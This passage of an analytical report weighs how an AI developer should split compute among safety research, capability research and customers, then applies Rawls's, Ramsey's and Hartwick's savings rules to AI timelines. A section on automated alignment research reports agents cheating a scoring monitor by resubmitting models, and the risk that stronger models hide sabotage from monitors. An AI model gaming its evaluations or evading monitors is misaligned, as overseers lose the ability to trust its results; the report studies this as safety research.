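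The short-run estimates are not conclusive, because customers may respond more strongly over several years as businesses find new uses for AI. But these estimates, and Gan's reading of Anthropic's 2026 accounts, suggest that capability research should give up the compute, contrary to the baseline answer. The claim that customers should give up the compute when they can use all that is freed therefore rests mainly on the starting assumptions.

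Gan also varies how quickly freed compute reaches customers. A slow handover doesn't make delay cheaper if it starts when the takeoff period ends, because ending that period later postpones every stage of the handover. If customers' use expands over 24 months, their budget has to reach 48 percent of services before capability research becomes the cheaper source, compared with 30 percent in the baseline. Delay becomes cheaper only if customers' ability to use compute grows over time regardless of when the takeoff period ends. Even then, capability research is the cheaper source at the 11.5 percent budget only if customers need more than 53.5 months from the start before they can use all the compute. In the cases he tests, the resulting cuts to research lower the risk by at most about a tenth of a percentage point.

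### One obedient developer

The developer in this model has no aims of its own. It divides its compute as the regulator orders, and the regulator can see every use. A real developer would have a reason to label capability research as safety research, and the AI Futures Project warns that regulators would struggle to tell the two apart.

Mislabelling does more harm when the compute comes from customers. Suppose a developer takes the 9.77 points from customers, reports them as safety research and uses them all to build stronger models. Capability research then has about 60 percent of compute instead of 50, and its pace rises by 9 percent. The rule would have accelerated the danger it was meant to reduce. If the same points came out of the capability budget and the developer cheated in the same way, capability research would simply continue at its old pace. A regulator who doubts the labels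 therefore has a reason to take the compute from capability research that doesn't appear in the comparison of costs. (Honest safety work can also speed up capability research, which is a separate problem for fixed rules.)

The model represents the rival only as a 12-month deadline. That figure comes from AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if US development stopped, although the group puts the present lead at four to eight months. The deadline doesn't restrict any of the schedules in the budget table, where the longest delay is about five months and the delay at the 11.5 percent budget is half a month. But a developer that delays by a few months could lose its lead over another US company. The group points out that a rule based on compute shares would apply equally to all leading US developers, which would reduce this problem among US companies but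 not with foreign competitors.

Gan also takes the growth of compute as given. This is reasonable for a year or two, since AI companies have to book much of their capacity years in advance, as The Indian Express reports in Anthropic's case. Over a longer period, a developer that served fewer customers would earn less and probably buy fewer chips. A developer that had to leave some of its chips idle might also buy fewer.

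The baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, because a very capable AI still under human control could help to align its successors. Dropping this assumption barely changes the threshold but greatly raises the risk. With a constant safety share of 14.5 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 85 percent if a quarter of the final state hazard continues and then declines as safety knowledge grows, and 99 percent if all of it continues. The reported fall to 51 percent therefore assumes that the world becomes safe at the moment AI surpasses the best human experts.

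Finally, the comparison counts all future services in full, as if no catastrophe could interrupt them. But with a constant safety share of 14.77 percent, the developer has only a 42 percent chance of reaching the end of the takeoff period without a catastrophe. Slowing capability research mostly hurts customers later, by making them wait longer for better models and freed chips, which a catastrophe may prevent them from ever receiving. An early cut in services would affect customers while most of them are still alive. Weighting services by the chance that anyone survives to use them would probably lower the estimated harm of slowing capability research, and the best source of compute would then depend on the probability of catastrophe.

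## Whether to spend early or wait for stronger models

A developer that has settled how much compute to set aside for safety still has to decide when to use it. If it starts now, it can use what it learns to protect every model it builds afterwards. If it waits a year or two, it will probably have many more chips and much better models to do the research.

### The case for starting now

Gan assumes that one month of safety research, at the starting share of 5 percent of compute, cuts the hazard of every later month by 8.3 percent. The value of that month therefore depends on how much hazard remains. If the remaining cumulative hazard is 1.2, the research removes about 0.1. If the developer waits until only 0.3 remains, the same research removes about 0.025.

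More chips can't fully make up for a late start. Under Gan's assumptions, a developer that moved all its compute into safety research would use 20 times the usual share but learn only 2.7 times as fast, so each halving of the hazard would still take 2.9 months. If the developer started with no safety knowledge, the strongest model in his scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet a monthly risk limit close to the one AI Futures Project suggested. Closing that gap would take at least 17 months even with every chip on safety research, so a developer that began six months before finishing the model would miss the limit.

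Institutions also take time to build. The members of AI Futures Project disagree about whether to slow AI development aggressively today, but they all favour trying moderate limits now so that regulators and auditors gain experience. They also warn that a plan to wait for a dangerous milestone may fail, because the government could change its mind or AI could pass worse milestones before everyone agreed it had reached the first.

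*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) points out that many early internet protocols were designed without security in mind. If researchers make safety features cheaper now, later developers are more likely to include them.

### Gan's front-loaded schedule

Front-loading safety research means doing more of it early. In Gan's main example, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 58 to 51 percent and leaves customers no worse off than spending a constant share of compute on safety research would. Changing the share just once achieves most of this reduction. If the developer starts by spending 25.8 percent of its compute on safety research and later drops to 5 percent, the probability is 52 percent.

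The drop to 5 percent comes when capability has covered 30 percent of its range, which by Gan's formulas happens around month 12 of 18. "Early" therefore means that the developer has roughly the first year to do the extra research. This is still before the most dangerous stretch, since three quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario comes in the last three months.

Gan also derives a general rule for the ratio of safety compute to customer compute. Wherever the regulator is free to adjust both, the best ratio grows each month at the rate:

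2g − 2λ/A − G + 2r − μ × pace of capability progress

Here *g* is the growth rate of safety research's productivity, λ is the current hazard and *A* is the hazard still ahead. *G* is the growth rate of compute, *r* is the discount rate and μ measures how much better models improve customer services. In the baseline, *g* is zero and *r* is tiny, so the ratio falls by at least 10.5 percent a month. It falls because less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce, and because a given share of compute becomes more valuable to customers as the fleet and the models improve.

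This result rests on three conditions:

- Lost services count equally at every date, however much service customers already receive.
- The danger ends with the takeoff period. If some of it continues, the ratio falls more slowly, but in the baseline it still falls.
- Safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. Five percent of a fleet eight times as large teaches the developer no more per month than 5 percent of the original fleet.

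The last condition is hard to believe in full, since researchers with eight times as many chips could surely run more experiments. If the part of learning that uses compute grew with the square root of compute, the growth of compute would no longer favour early spending, but the shrinking danger still would.

The growth models of Jones and Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies want more safety, lead to the opposite conclusion because they omit the condition about services. Gan's square root corresponds to a γ of only 0.5 in these models, where γ is the rate at which extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 or above, growing compute and better models no longer make the customers' share more valuable, so this reason for spending early disappears. The short-run price data in the previous section suggest a γ close to 1. The case for spending early is therefore stronger when it is based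 on the danger still ahead than when it is based on the rising value of customer services.

### The same compute at different times

Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute a month for six months, 200 a month for the next six and 400 a month for the six after that. It could give safety research a constant 10 percent. It could instead give 20 percent for the first six months and 8.3 percent afterwards, which uses the same total, or 20 percent and then 5 percent, which uses less.

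The table applies Gan's learning formula to the three plans. It shows protection as the remaining hazard, where 100 is the hazard of the same model advancing at the same pace with no safety knowledge.

| | Constant 10% | 20%, then 8.3% | 20%, then 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety compute, months 1–6 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Safety compute, months 7–12 | 120 | 100 | 60 |
| Safety compute, months 13–18 | 240 | 200 | 120 |
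| Total safety compute | 420 | 420 | 300 |
| Remaining hazard after 6 months | 54 | 46 | 46 |
| Remaining hazard after 12 months | 29 | 25 | 27 |
| Remaining hazard after 18 months | 15 | 14 | 16 |

With the same total compute, the front-loaded plan gives more protection at all three dates. Its extra 60 units double the safety share in the first half-year. In the last half-year, when the fleet is four times as large, the same 60 units would raise the share by only 2.5 percentage points.

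A developer can cut back too far after a strong start. Dropping to 5 percent saves 29 percent of the compute, but this plan falls behind the constant share after about 14 and a half months, just before the danger peaks in Gan's scenario.

The advantage of the front-loaded plan shrinks if learning depends partly on the amount of compute. With the square-root version, the remaining hazard after 18 months is 8.8 under the front-loaded plan that ends at 8.3 percent and 9.2 under the constant share. If safety research instead became twice as productive every six months, the constant share would finish slightly ahead, with a remaining hazard of 1.27 against 1.32. If productivity grew faster than the fleet, holding some compute back would let the developer learn more by the end.

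### The case for waiting

Compute growth alone is a better reason to postpone stronger models than to postpone safety research. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts capability research a year late can follow its original schedule with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50. It could spend that year entirely on safety research and then keep most of its chips on safety while it builds the stronger models.

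Gan estimates that this plan would leave an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed, even if safety research were only 69 percent as productive as in the baseline. Customers would get no service until month 30 and would lose 13 percent of the value over five years. At baseline productivity, a version with seven and a half months of initial research would meet the same risk limit, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the value.

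A stronger argument for waiting is that better models may do more safety research per chip. Models have improved quickly at related work. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. But speed is easy to measure, and faster training code helps capability research at least as much as safety research.

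Gan's formula shows how much more productive safety research must become to justify waiting. Its productivity has to grow by more than 5.5 percent a month for the best ratio of safety to customer compute to rise at any point. If productivity rises steadily with capability, it has to more than triple over the takeoff period. A smaller rise could be enough if early knowledge also loses value as models get stronger, for example because a method for detecting deception stops working on them.

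### What automated researchers have done

Recent evidence on safety research by AI comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small open models:

- agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy)
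- obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards (jailbreaks)
- following instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deceiving people
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it on several tests. The agents could build on one another's results.

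Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also improved behaviour on tests the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience and up to eight hours each, proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips that trained the small models, while the researchers received $150 an hour. When Chen and colleagues gave new agents a human idea to start from, they did no better than agents that chose their own starting point.

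The comparison was tilted in the agents' favour. They could test a method and improve it, while the humans had to submit theirs untested, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. In Anthropic's most striking figures, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and people closed 20 percent, but these figures compare Claude's best methods with the average human proposal. Against the best human proposal, Claude's advantage was only 20 percent. Chen and colleagues treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

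In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5's work closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for Anthropic's full training of the released Opus 4.8. If a weaker model can already help align a stronger one, a developer has less reason to wait for the stronger one. But the trial measured only the same ten failures, so it doesn't show that 60 hours of work could replace the full training.

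Chen and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their tests only approximate how a model behaves in real use. They didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training, and they checked for damage to only a few capabilities. A new or rare failure may have no test. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would also take days. Safety could then improve more slowly than capability.

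The experiment also didn't compare older and newer models as researchers, so although it shows that current models can do some safety work cheaply, it doesn't show how fast models' productivity is rising. The case for waiting depends on that rate.

### Trusting the researcher

Waiting for a stronger model helps only if people can rely on its work. A stronger model might be better at hiding the kind of sabotage that AI Futures Project worries about. In the August experiment, the monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was simple, such as resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a future agent might.

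A model's alignment research could mislead people even if the model had no hidden aims. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that much of alignment research consists of judgments that people are bad at checking, such as whether good behaviour in a test means good behaviour in use. They argue that training a model to produce research that people approve of will leave mainly the errors that people don't notice.

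Combined results are also less reliable when their errors coincide. Suppose three tests each have a 10 percent chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 percent. If the same AI designed all three and they tend to miss the same things, it could be as high as 10 percent. Copies of one model share their training, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide than those of separate human teams. In most sciences, later failures expose such mistakes, but here the failure could be the catastrophe that the research was supposed to prevent.

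Researchers can still use AI for safety work. Chen and colleagues chose tasks where they could use tests written in advance to check whether a method works, which is safer than asking people to judge an open-ended argument. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using automated researchers to test and improve the methods for evaluating AI work.

If reliable tests exist, a developer can leave some of the search for better training methods to future models, which may need fewer resources to do it. The developer has much less reason to postpone designing those tests and learning when to trust them, because it needs the results before it can rely on the future models.

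### When to slow down

AI Futures Project argues that a month of delay is more valuable once models are strong, because moving too fast is more dangerous then and the models can use the month to help with alignment and governance. The group therefore sees a drawback in limiting capability research to a constant share of compute, since most of the time gained comes while models are still relatively weak.

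This doesn't contradict Gan's front-loading result, which is about when to spend compute on safety. A developer could front-load its safety research without delaying any model, by using compute that would otherwise serve customers, and save any delay for later.

The two do differ on when to slow down. When customers can lose a larger share of their services, Gan's best schedules also cut capability research, mostly at the start. An early cut gives more time to learn before every later model and prolongs the use of only the weak models.

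Gan's formulas give a rough estimate of the difference between pausing early and pausing late. Suppose a developer stops improving its models for one month, keeps safety research at 5 percent of compute, and then resumes its original schedule. If it pauses at the beginning, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 72 percent. If it waits until models are halfway through the capability range, around month 15, the probability falls only to about 74 percent. The later pause helps less because there is less danger left to prevent by then, and the model in use during the extra month is much more dangerous.

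For the later pause to do as much good as an early one, safety research would have to be about twice as productive by then as at the start. If the developer also took its strongest model out of use during the pause, research would have to be only about a third more productive. AI Futures Project may well be right that strong models would improve research by that much, but nobody has measured the effect.

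The group also describes a case in which slowing down early is better. If a developer can't yet protect its models from theft, slowing down before the models become very capable leaves rivals less to steal while the developer improves its security.

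## Rules for saving between generations

Economists and philosophers have studied a similar trade-off for whole societies. People can consume everything they produce, or consume less and leave more machines, schools and knowledge to later generations. The philosopher John Rawls, the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey and the economist John Hartwick each proposed a rule for how much to leave.

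### Rawls's savings problem

Rawls took up the question in sections 44 to 46 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The book tests principles of justice with a thought experiment called the original position, in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or social position. Rawls argues that they would allow economic inequality only where it benefits the worst-off group, a rule he calls the difference principle.

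A society can't apply this principle until it knows how much to save. If it invested less, it could pay its poorest members more today, but its poorest members in fifty years would have less. Rawls counts machinery as savings, along with education and the knowledge, culture and skills that just institutions depend on.

The difference principle alone can't determine how much each generation should save. If the first generation saves, it ends up poorer than the generations that inherit its savings, and they can't compensate it. A rule that put the poorest generation first would therefore require it to save nothing.

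Rawls extends the veil of ignorance to time, so the people choosing a savings rule don't know which generation they belong to or whether their society is rich or poor. They have to agree on a rate of saving for each level of wealth, assuming that every other generation follows the same rule. To find a fair rate, they compare what they would be willing to save for their children with what they would feel entitled to expect from their parents.

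The parties behind the veil of ignorance also give no generation less weight merely because it comes later, since people living now have no better reason to discount later generations than later generations have to discount them. The parties may still allow for uncertainty about the future.

### Why required saving rises and then stops

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that the schedule has two stages. In the accumulation stage, each generation has to add to what it inherited so that later generations can establish just institutions. In the maintenance stage, those institutions are secure, and each generation only has to preserve them and the wealth they depend on.

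Poorer generations save a smaller fraction of their income because saving is harder for them. Suppose a person needs $900 a year for food and shelter. Saving 10 percent leaves nothing above that minimum if income is $1,000 a person, but leaves $3,600 above it if income is $5,000. A schedule might therefore set the rate at 2 percent for the lower income and 10 percent for the higher one. These rates are invented, since Rawls thought nobody could define precise ones.

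The purpose of required saving is to make just institutions possible, not to make later people rich, so the requirement ends once those institutions are secure. Net saving can then fall to zero, although people still have to replace whatever wears out. Rawls thought that a just society doesn't need great wealth and that too much could be a hindrance. People may save more for some grand project, but justice doesn't require it.

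Living voters decide how much their society saves, and Rawls accepts that a democratic government can't overrule them. He adds that they may decide unjustly, especially since the people who would suffer have no vote, and that citizens may then resist through means such as civil disobedience.

Rawls gives only a vague outline of when saving may stop, and a generation that wants to consume more has a reason to declare its institutions secure too early.

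Philosophers also disagree about what people should do after reaching it. Picchio (2024) summarises several positions in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*. Frédéric Gaspart and Axel Gosseries think that further saving is generally unjust, while Daniel Attas permits it if the worst off benefit. Picchio argues that people behind the veil of ignorance would require it. In *The Just Savings Principle*, Brandstedt (2021) questions whether Rawls's principle leads to an economy without growth.

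### The principle people would want their predecessors to have followed

Rawls's original argument did not explain why the people behind the veil of ignorance would agree to save for later generations. They know they all live at the same time, and he assumes they want as much as possible for themselves. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and nothing the present generation chooses can change that.

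Suppose a generation has 4 units of income if its predecessors saved and 2 if they didn't. Saving for the next generation costs 1 unit. The table shows what the present generation has left to consume.

| | Earlier generations saved | Earlier generations did not save |
|---|---|---|
| The present generation saves | 3 | 1 |
| The present generation does not save | 4 | 2 |

The present generation consumes more by not saving, whatever earlier generations did. To avoid a rule that requires no saving, Rawls assumed in 1971 that the people choosing the rule care about their descendants, much as parents care about their children. The philosopher Jane English objected that he had built the answer into the assumptions instead of deriving it from the theory. Rawls later accepted that this solution was defective.

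In *Political Liberalism* (1993) and *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls dropped the assumption that people care about their descendants, and instead required them to choose the savings principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. In the example, this leaves only the cases in which every generation does the same thing. The present generation consumes 3 if all generations save and 2 if none do, so even self-interested people would choose saving.

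The new condition fits Rawls's method, because he asks which principles would be just if everyone complied with them. But in the seminar talk *The good news about just saving*, Mogensen points out that the condition is hard to interpret. If people simply choose what they would most like their ancestors to have saved, they will favour a very high rate, since their ancestors' saving costs them nothing. They also have to save at that rate themselves, and Rawls doesn't explain how they should weigh the benefit of their ancestors' saving against the cost of their own. Mogensen also asks why Rawls applies such a condition to saving but not to his other principles.

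Wall (2003) argues in *Just Savings and the Difference Principle* that the reasons behind the later savings principle count against the difference principle itself and favour a less egalitarian principle.

### The generation that only pays

Self-interested people would gladly accept the later principle if they knew somebody had saved for them. But behind the veil, they also don't know whether they are the first generation to save, which would have to save without inheriting anything. Picchio illustrates the problem with invented levels of income and wealth. His third option, which he calls the positive savings principle, requires every generation to leave more than it received.

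| | First generation | Second | Third | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rawls's two stages | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Positive savings principle | 1 | 3 | 4 | More than 5 |

Rawls had replied in 1971 that benefits can pass only from earlier people to later ones, and that this is neither just nor unjust because nobody can change it. He was right about the direction, but a society still chooses how much the first generation gives up, and people can reasonably ask whether that amount is fair.

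Picchio argues in reply that people behind the veil should choose the plan with the best possible outcome, a rule known as maximax. If they instead wanted to make the worst outcome as good as possible, they would choose no saving, because 2 is better than 1. He considers maximax reasonable when nobody can estimate the probabilities, there is a lot to gain and the worst outcome is bearable. He thinks all three conditions hold here, since the number of generations is unknown, the gains from saving build up and the first generation gives up little.

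A less optimistic rule can also favor saving. If the four columns were equally likely, Rawls's plan would average 3.5 and no saving would average 2. Picchio denies that people behind the veil could assign such probabilities, but someone who did could accept the risk of being in the first generation because saving has the higher average.

Maximax also leads to a different conclusion from Rawls's modest one. Later generations do best under the positive savings principle, so people using maximax would choose it and commit every generation to economic growth. Picchio accepts this result, though he acknowledges that Rawls wouldn't.

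A reviewer put a harder case to Picchio, in which every generation but the last stays at level 1 so that the last can be extremely rich. Maximax seems to recommend this plan. Picchio replies that people in Rawls's theory can't imagine themselves as the last generation, because they see society as continuing from one generation to the next. This reply doesn't remove the difficulty, because a plan could keep the first hundred generations at level 1 and make all later ones extremely rich, and maximax would still prefer it to Rawls's plan.

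Mogensen instead supposes that people behind the veil follow evidential decision theory, choosing the option they would be happiest to learn they had chosen. Under the rival theory, causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter, not what it reveals.

In the earlier example, causal decision theory favours not saving because the present generation can't change what earlier generations did. But if every generation follows the same principle, choosing to save is evidence that earlier generations saved too. Expected consumption is therefore 3 given that the present generation saves and 2 given that it doesn't, so evidential decision theory favours saving.

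Mogensen argues that Rawls's theory already depends on the same reasoning, so it is not just a trick to rescue one principle. Everyone behind the veil has the same information and thinks alike, so Rawls ignores the possibility of disagreement. Mogensen points out that one person's choice is only evidence that the others will choose the same way, not a cause of their choices.

Mogensen also uses the theory to answer a challenge from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. Suppose one option is for the first generation to consume everything and have no descendants. If people behind the veil could really choose this, it seems they must be the first generation, because otherwise they wouldn't exist. They would then have no reason to save. Mogensen replies that this follows only if their choice determines how many generations there are. If it is only evidence of the number, they may belong to a later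 generation, and they would rather learn that they live in a long-lasting society that grows richer over time.

Evidential decision theory is disputed, and Mogensen doesn't use it to calculate a rate of saving. He says the amount depends on the further rule people use to weigh what they give up against the good news about their ancestors. Both philosophers explain why people who don't know their generation might agree to save, but once people do know, the first generation still gives something up without receiving anything.

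### Ramsey's greatest total well-being

Ramsey approached the problem as a utilitarian in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). Utilitarians want the greatest total well-being and count everyone's equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) credits him with a framework precise enough to study how much of its output a nation should invest.

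The simplest version needs three numbers:

- *r* is the yearly return on capital, after replacing what wears out.
- *d* is the time preference, the rate at which well-being loses weight merely because it comes later.
- *n* is the aversion to inequality, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer (γ in the growth models described earlier).

If people give up one unit of consumption this year, they can have 1 + *r* units next year. At the best rate of saving, the extra *r* exactly makes up for two losses. Next year's well-being counts for less by *d*, and because people are richer by then, each extra unit is worth less to them by *n* times the growth rate of consumption, *g*. This gives:

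r = d + n × g, so g = (r − d) / n

Economists call the first of these the Ramsey equation. In the simplest model, the return stays constant and all income comes from capital, so capital has to grow at the same rate as consumption. If people save a fraction *s* of their income, capital grows by *s* × *r* a year. Setting this equal to *g* gives the best fraction to save:

s = (r − d) / (n × r)

Suppose the return is 5 percent and *n* is 2. If *d* is zero, consumption should grow by 2.5 percent a year, which requires people to save 50 percent of their income. If *d* is 1 percent, consumption should grow by 2 percent a year and they have to save 40 percent.

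Suppose capital worth 1,000 yields an income of 50 a year. People who save nothing can consume all 50 every year. If they save half their income each year, they start by consuming 25 and need about 28 years to reach the 50 they could have consumed from the start. After another 28 years, their successors consume 100. The total gain is very large because growth continues without end, but many of the people who make the sacrifice won't live to see it.

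When *d* is zero, the return cancels out and the formula becomes 1/*n*. If *n* is 2, the best saving rate is then 50 percent whether capital earns 5 percent or 1 percent. The rate is 67 percent if *n* is 1.5 and 25 percent if *n* is 4. Mogensen cites a 1996 paper in which the economist Kenneth Arrow discussed a model with a best rate of at least two thirds of output. Arrow regarded saving that much as an unacceptable strain on the present generation.

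A high time preference would lower these rates. Ramsey himself discounted the distant future in a 1925 talk, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, where he said that everything would die one day but that the present value of this was almost nothing. By 1928 he rejected such discounting. Economists still disagree about it, and *Discounting for Public Policy* (Greaves 2017) surveys the arguments on both sides.

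Allowing for the chance that later generations never exist is different from caring less about them, and it barely changes the best saving rate unless the chance is large. For example, using a 0.1 percent yearly chance of human extinction as *d* lowers the best rate only from 50 to 49 percent.

### Why Rawls thought the demands excessive

Rawls agreed that well-being shouldn't count for less merely because it comes later. But he thought that without discounting, utilitarianism could demand heavy sacrifices from poor generations to benefit much richer ones. For example, because the simple formula doesn't include income, it implies that a society on the edge of hunger should save half its income, just as a rich one should.

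Rawls objected to adding up gains and losses across different people. A utilitarian accepts a loss to one generation if later generations gain more in total. Rawls rejected this reasoning among people living at the same time and found it even harder to justify between generations. Population growth can make the utilitarian demands on earlier generations even heavier, because more capital may support more people, whose well-being also counts.

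Utilitarians could reduce the required saving by raising *d*. To bring the saving rate down to 10 percent in the example, they would need a time preference of 4 percent a year. The well-being of someone living 50 years from now would then count for about a seventh as much as that of someone alive today. Rawls thought such adjustments only hide a mistake in the underlying principle. In his view, discounting has no moral appeal of its own, and people choose the discount rate because it gives a more acceptable answer.

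His criticism is strongest against the use of time preference. Raising *n* is easier to defend, because it reflects the plausible view that a dollar matters more to a poor generation than to a rich one. But even with a high *n*, utilitarianism sets no limit on what one generation can owe others if the total benefit is large enough, whereas Rawls's principle does.

### Hartwick's rule

Rawls's account and the simple Ramsey model largely leave out resources that people can use up. A generation could leave its descendants more factories and schools while selling all the oil. Picchio notes that D. Clayton Hubin was the first to criticise this gap in Rawls's account.

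Hartwick proposed a rule for this problem in 1977. People who use up an exhaustible resource should invest the resource rent, which is the income left after extraction costs, in lasting capital. Under the rule, a country that sells oil for $100 million and spends $30 million extracting it should invest the remaining $70 million in machines, roads or education rather than spend it on consumption. At a return of 5 percent, that investment would bring in $3.5 million a year after the oil is gone.

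Following the rule every year keeps consumption constant forever, even as the resource runs out, if prices reflect how scarce the resource is, the population does not grow, and capital can replace the resource in production. If the population grows by 1 percent a year while total consumption stays the same, each person's consumption falls by about 1 percent a year.

The condition about replacement is the hardest to meet. A country may be able to replace oil with solar panels, but it can't replace an extinct species with a factory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Chris Armstrong argues that losing biodiversity threatens forms of value that have no substitute. Following Hartwick's rule can't make up for such a loss, so a generation that wants to protect its successors would have to preserve some things instead of using them and investing the proceeds.

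### How the three rules differ

The table compares the rules, using the simple constant-return model for Ramsey.

| | Rawls | Ramsey | Hartwick |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people save | Capital of every kind, including the knowledge and skills behind just institutions | Productive capital | Income from using up a resource, turned into lasting capital |
| How much | A fraction that rises with wealth, with no exact figures | (r − d) / (n × r) of income | All of the resource income left after extraction costs |
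| For whom | Later generations, until they can live under secure just institutions | Everyone who will live, for the greatest total well-being | Later generations, so that they can consume as much as the present one |
| When saving may stop | When just institutions are secure, apart from upkeep | Not while the return exceeds the time preference | When people stop using up the resource, apart from upkeep |

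Rawls's rule would require a poor country with no reliable courts and no exhaustible resource to save a little, and Hartwick's would require it to save nothing. Ramsey's formula would require it to save half its income, assuming a 5 percent return, an *n* of 2 and no time preference. If the country became rich and its institutions were secure, Rawls's rule would no longer require any net saving, but Ramsey's formula would still require half.

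If the rich country then discovered oil, Hartwick's rule would require it to invest all the rent. Rawls's rule would require it to invest only enough for its institutions to survive once the oil ran out. That could be much less than the rent if the country could remain just while consuming less, because Rawls's rule, unlike Hartwick's, allows consumption to fall.

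## Whether those rules fit AI development timelines

Rawls, Ramsey and Hartwick wrote about societies that save over decades, whereas an AI developer reallocates its chips every few months. Nobody appears to have published an account of what their rules would require a developer to do with its compute, so the application below is this report's own.

*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) makes a Rawlsian case for safety work before deployment. It applies Rawls's principles for people who live at the same time, which he meant to govern the "basic structure" of society, its main political, legal and economic institutions. Iason Gabriel, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that AI now shapes that structure because it helps decide who gets bail, a loan or a welfare payment. He argues that a company can't justify using AI there by its private goals alone and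 has to give reasons that the public could accept. He concludes that developers should test these systems before deployment and explain in non-technical language how they perform. However, his argument rests on fairness to the people whom the systems affect, and it doesn't settle how much safety work is enough.

*Artificial General Intelligence and Planetary Justice* (2025) invokes the just savings principle as a duty to preserve the conditions needed for justice in the future. The paper uses the principle to argue that AI-driven economies should stay within ecological limits, which is a separate issue from how a developer should budget its compute.

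The work most similar in form is about donors. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a tool that calculates how fast funders should spend their capital on reducing AI risk. They tentatively recommend at least 5 percent a year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. The actual rate at the time was at most 3 percent. In a simpler model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate is 5 percent a year for the first decade if AGI is about ten years away, and zero for the first 50 years if the median estimate is 100 years.

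In these models, "saving" means almost the opposite of what it means for Rawls. A funder who saves keeps money invested instead of funding safety work now. A developer that uses compute for safety research is saving in Rawls's sense, because it gives something up now to protect people later. The funder also earns interest while waiting, but a developer can't store unused chip time.

### Safeguards instead of wealth

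Suppose a developer starts with Gan's split, in which 50 of every 100 units of compute go to capability research, 5 to safety research and 45 to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. Its safeguards are not yet secure, and outside testers have too little access and can't reliably tell whether a model is hiding an ability.

Rawls's principle requires saving for the sake of just institutions, and a stronger model doesn't by itself give anyone a working regulator or a reliable test. If the equivalent in AI is the ability to check models and stop them, only the 5 units clearly count as saving. A growth economist could also count capability research, since it gives up services today for better ones later, and the developer could then claim to save 55 percent of its compute. Picchio's own alternative, which requires continual economic growth, would be more favorable to capability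 research than Rawls's principle is.

As Picchio explains, Rawls also ranks saving after basic liberties and fair opportunity but before the difference principle, so a society may not raise the living standards of its poorest members if doing so would undermine just institutions later. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't excuse weak safeguards by pointing to how much its products help poor people today. A strict ranking is hard to apply to risks, though, because almost any release could carry some tiny danger to later institutions, and giving that danger absolute priority would forbid nearly every release.

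The stopping point fits well too. A developer could define it in advance, for example as the stage when independent testers find nearly all the faults deliberately planted in a model and an outside body can halt a release. From then on, the developer would be responsible only for upkeep. But upkeep is more demanding in AI than in most institutions, because each new model needs new tests and monitoring grows with use. A new model might also defeat safeguards that worked on the last one, so a fast-moving developer could reach the stopping point with one model and return to the accumulation stage with the next.

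Rawls asks less of those who have less. This is reasonable between companies only while the smaller company's models are also less dangerous. Losing a tenth of its chips hurts a start-up with few chips more than it hurts a large company, but the amount of safety work its models need depends on how dangerous they are.

The same idea is harder to defend for one developer over time. Under Rawls's pattern, the safety share would rise as the fleet grows. This matches the growth models, in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call safety a luxury. The table uses Gan's learning formula to compare a rising schedule with the same shares in reverse order. Total compute is 100 units a month for six months, then 200, then 400. Remaining hazard is again set to 100 for the same model with no safety knowledge.

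| | 5%, then 10%, then 15% | 15%, then 10%, then 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Total safety compute | 510 | 330 |
| Remaining hazard after 6 months | 60 | 49 |
| Remaining hazard after 12 months | 32 | 26 |
| Remaining hazard after 18 months | 16 | 16 |

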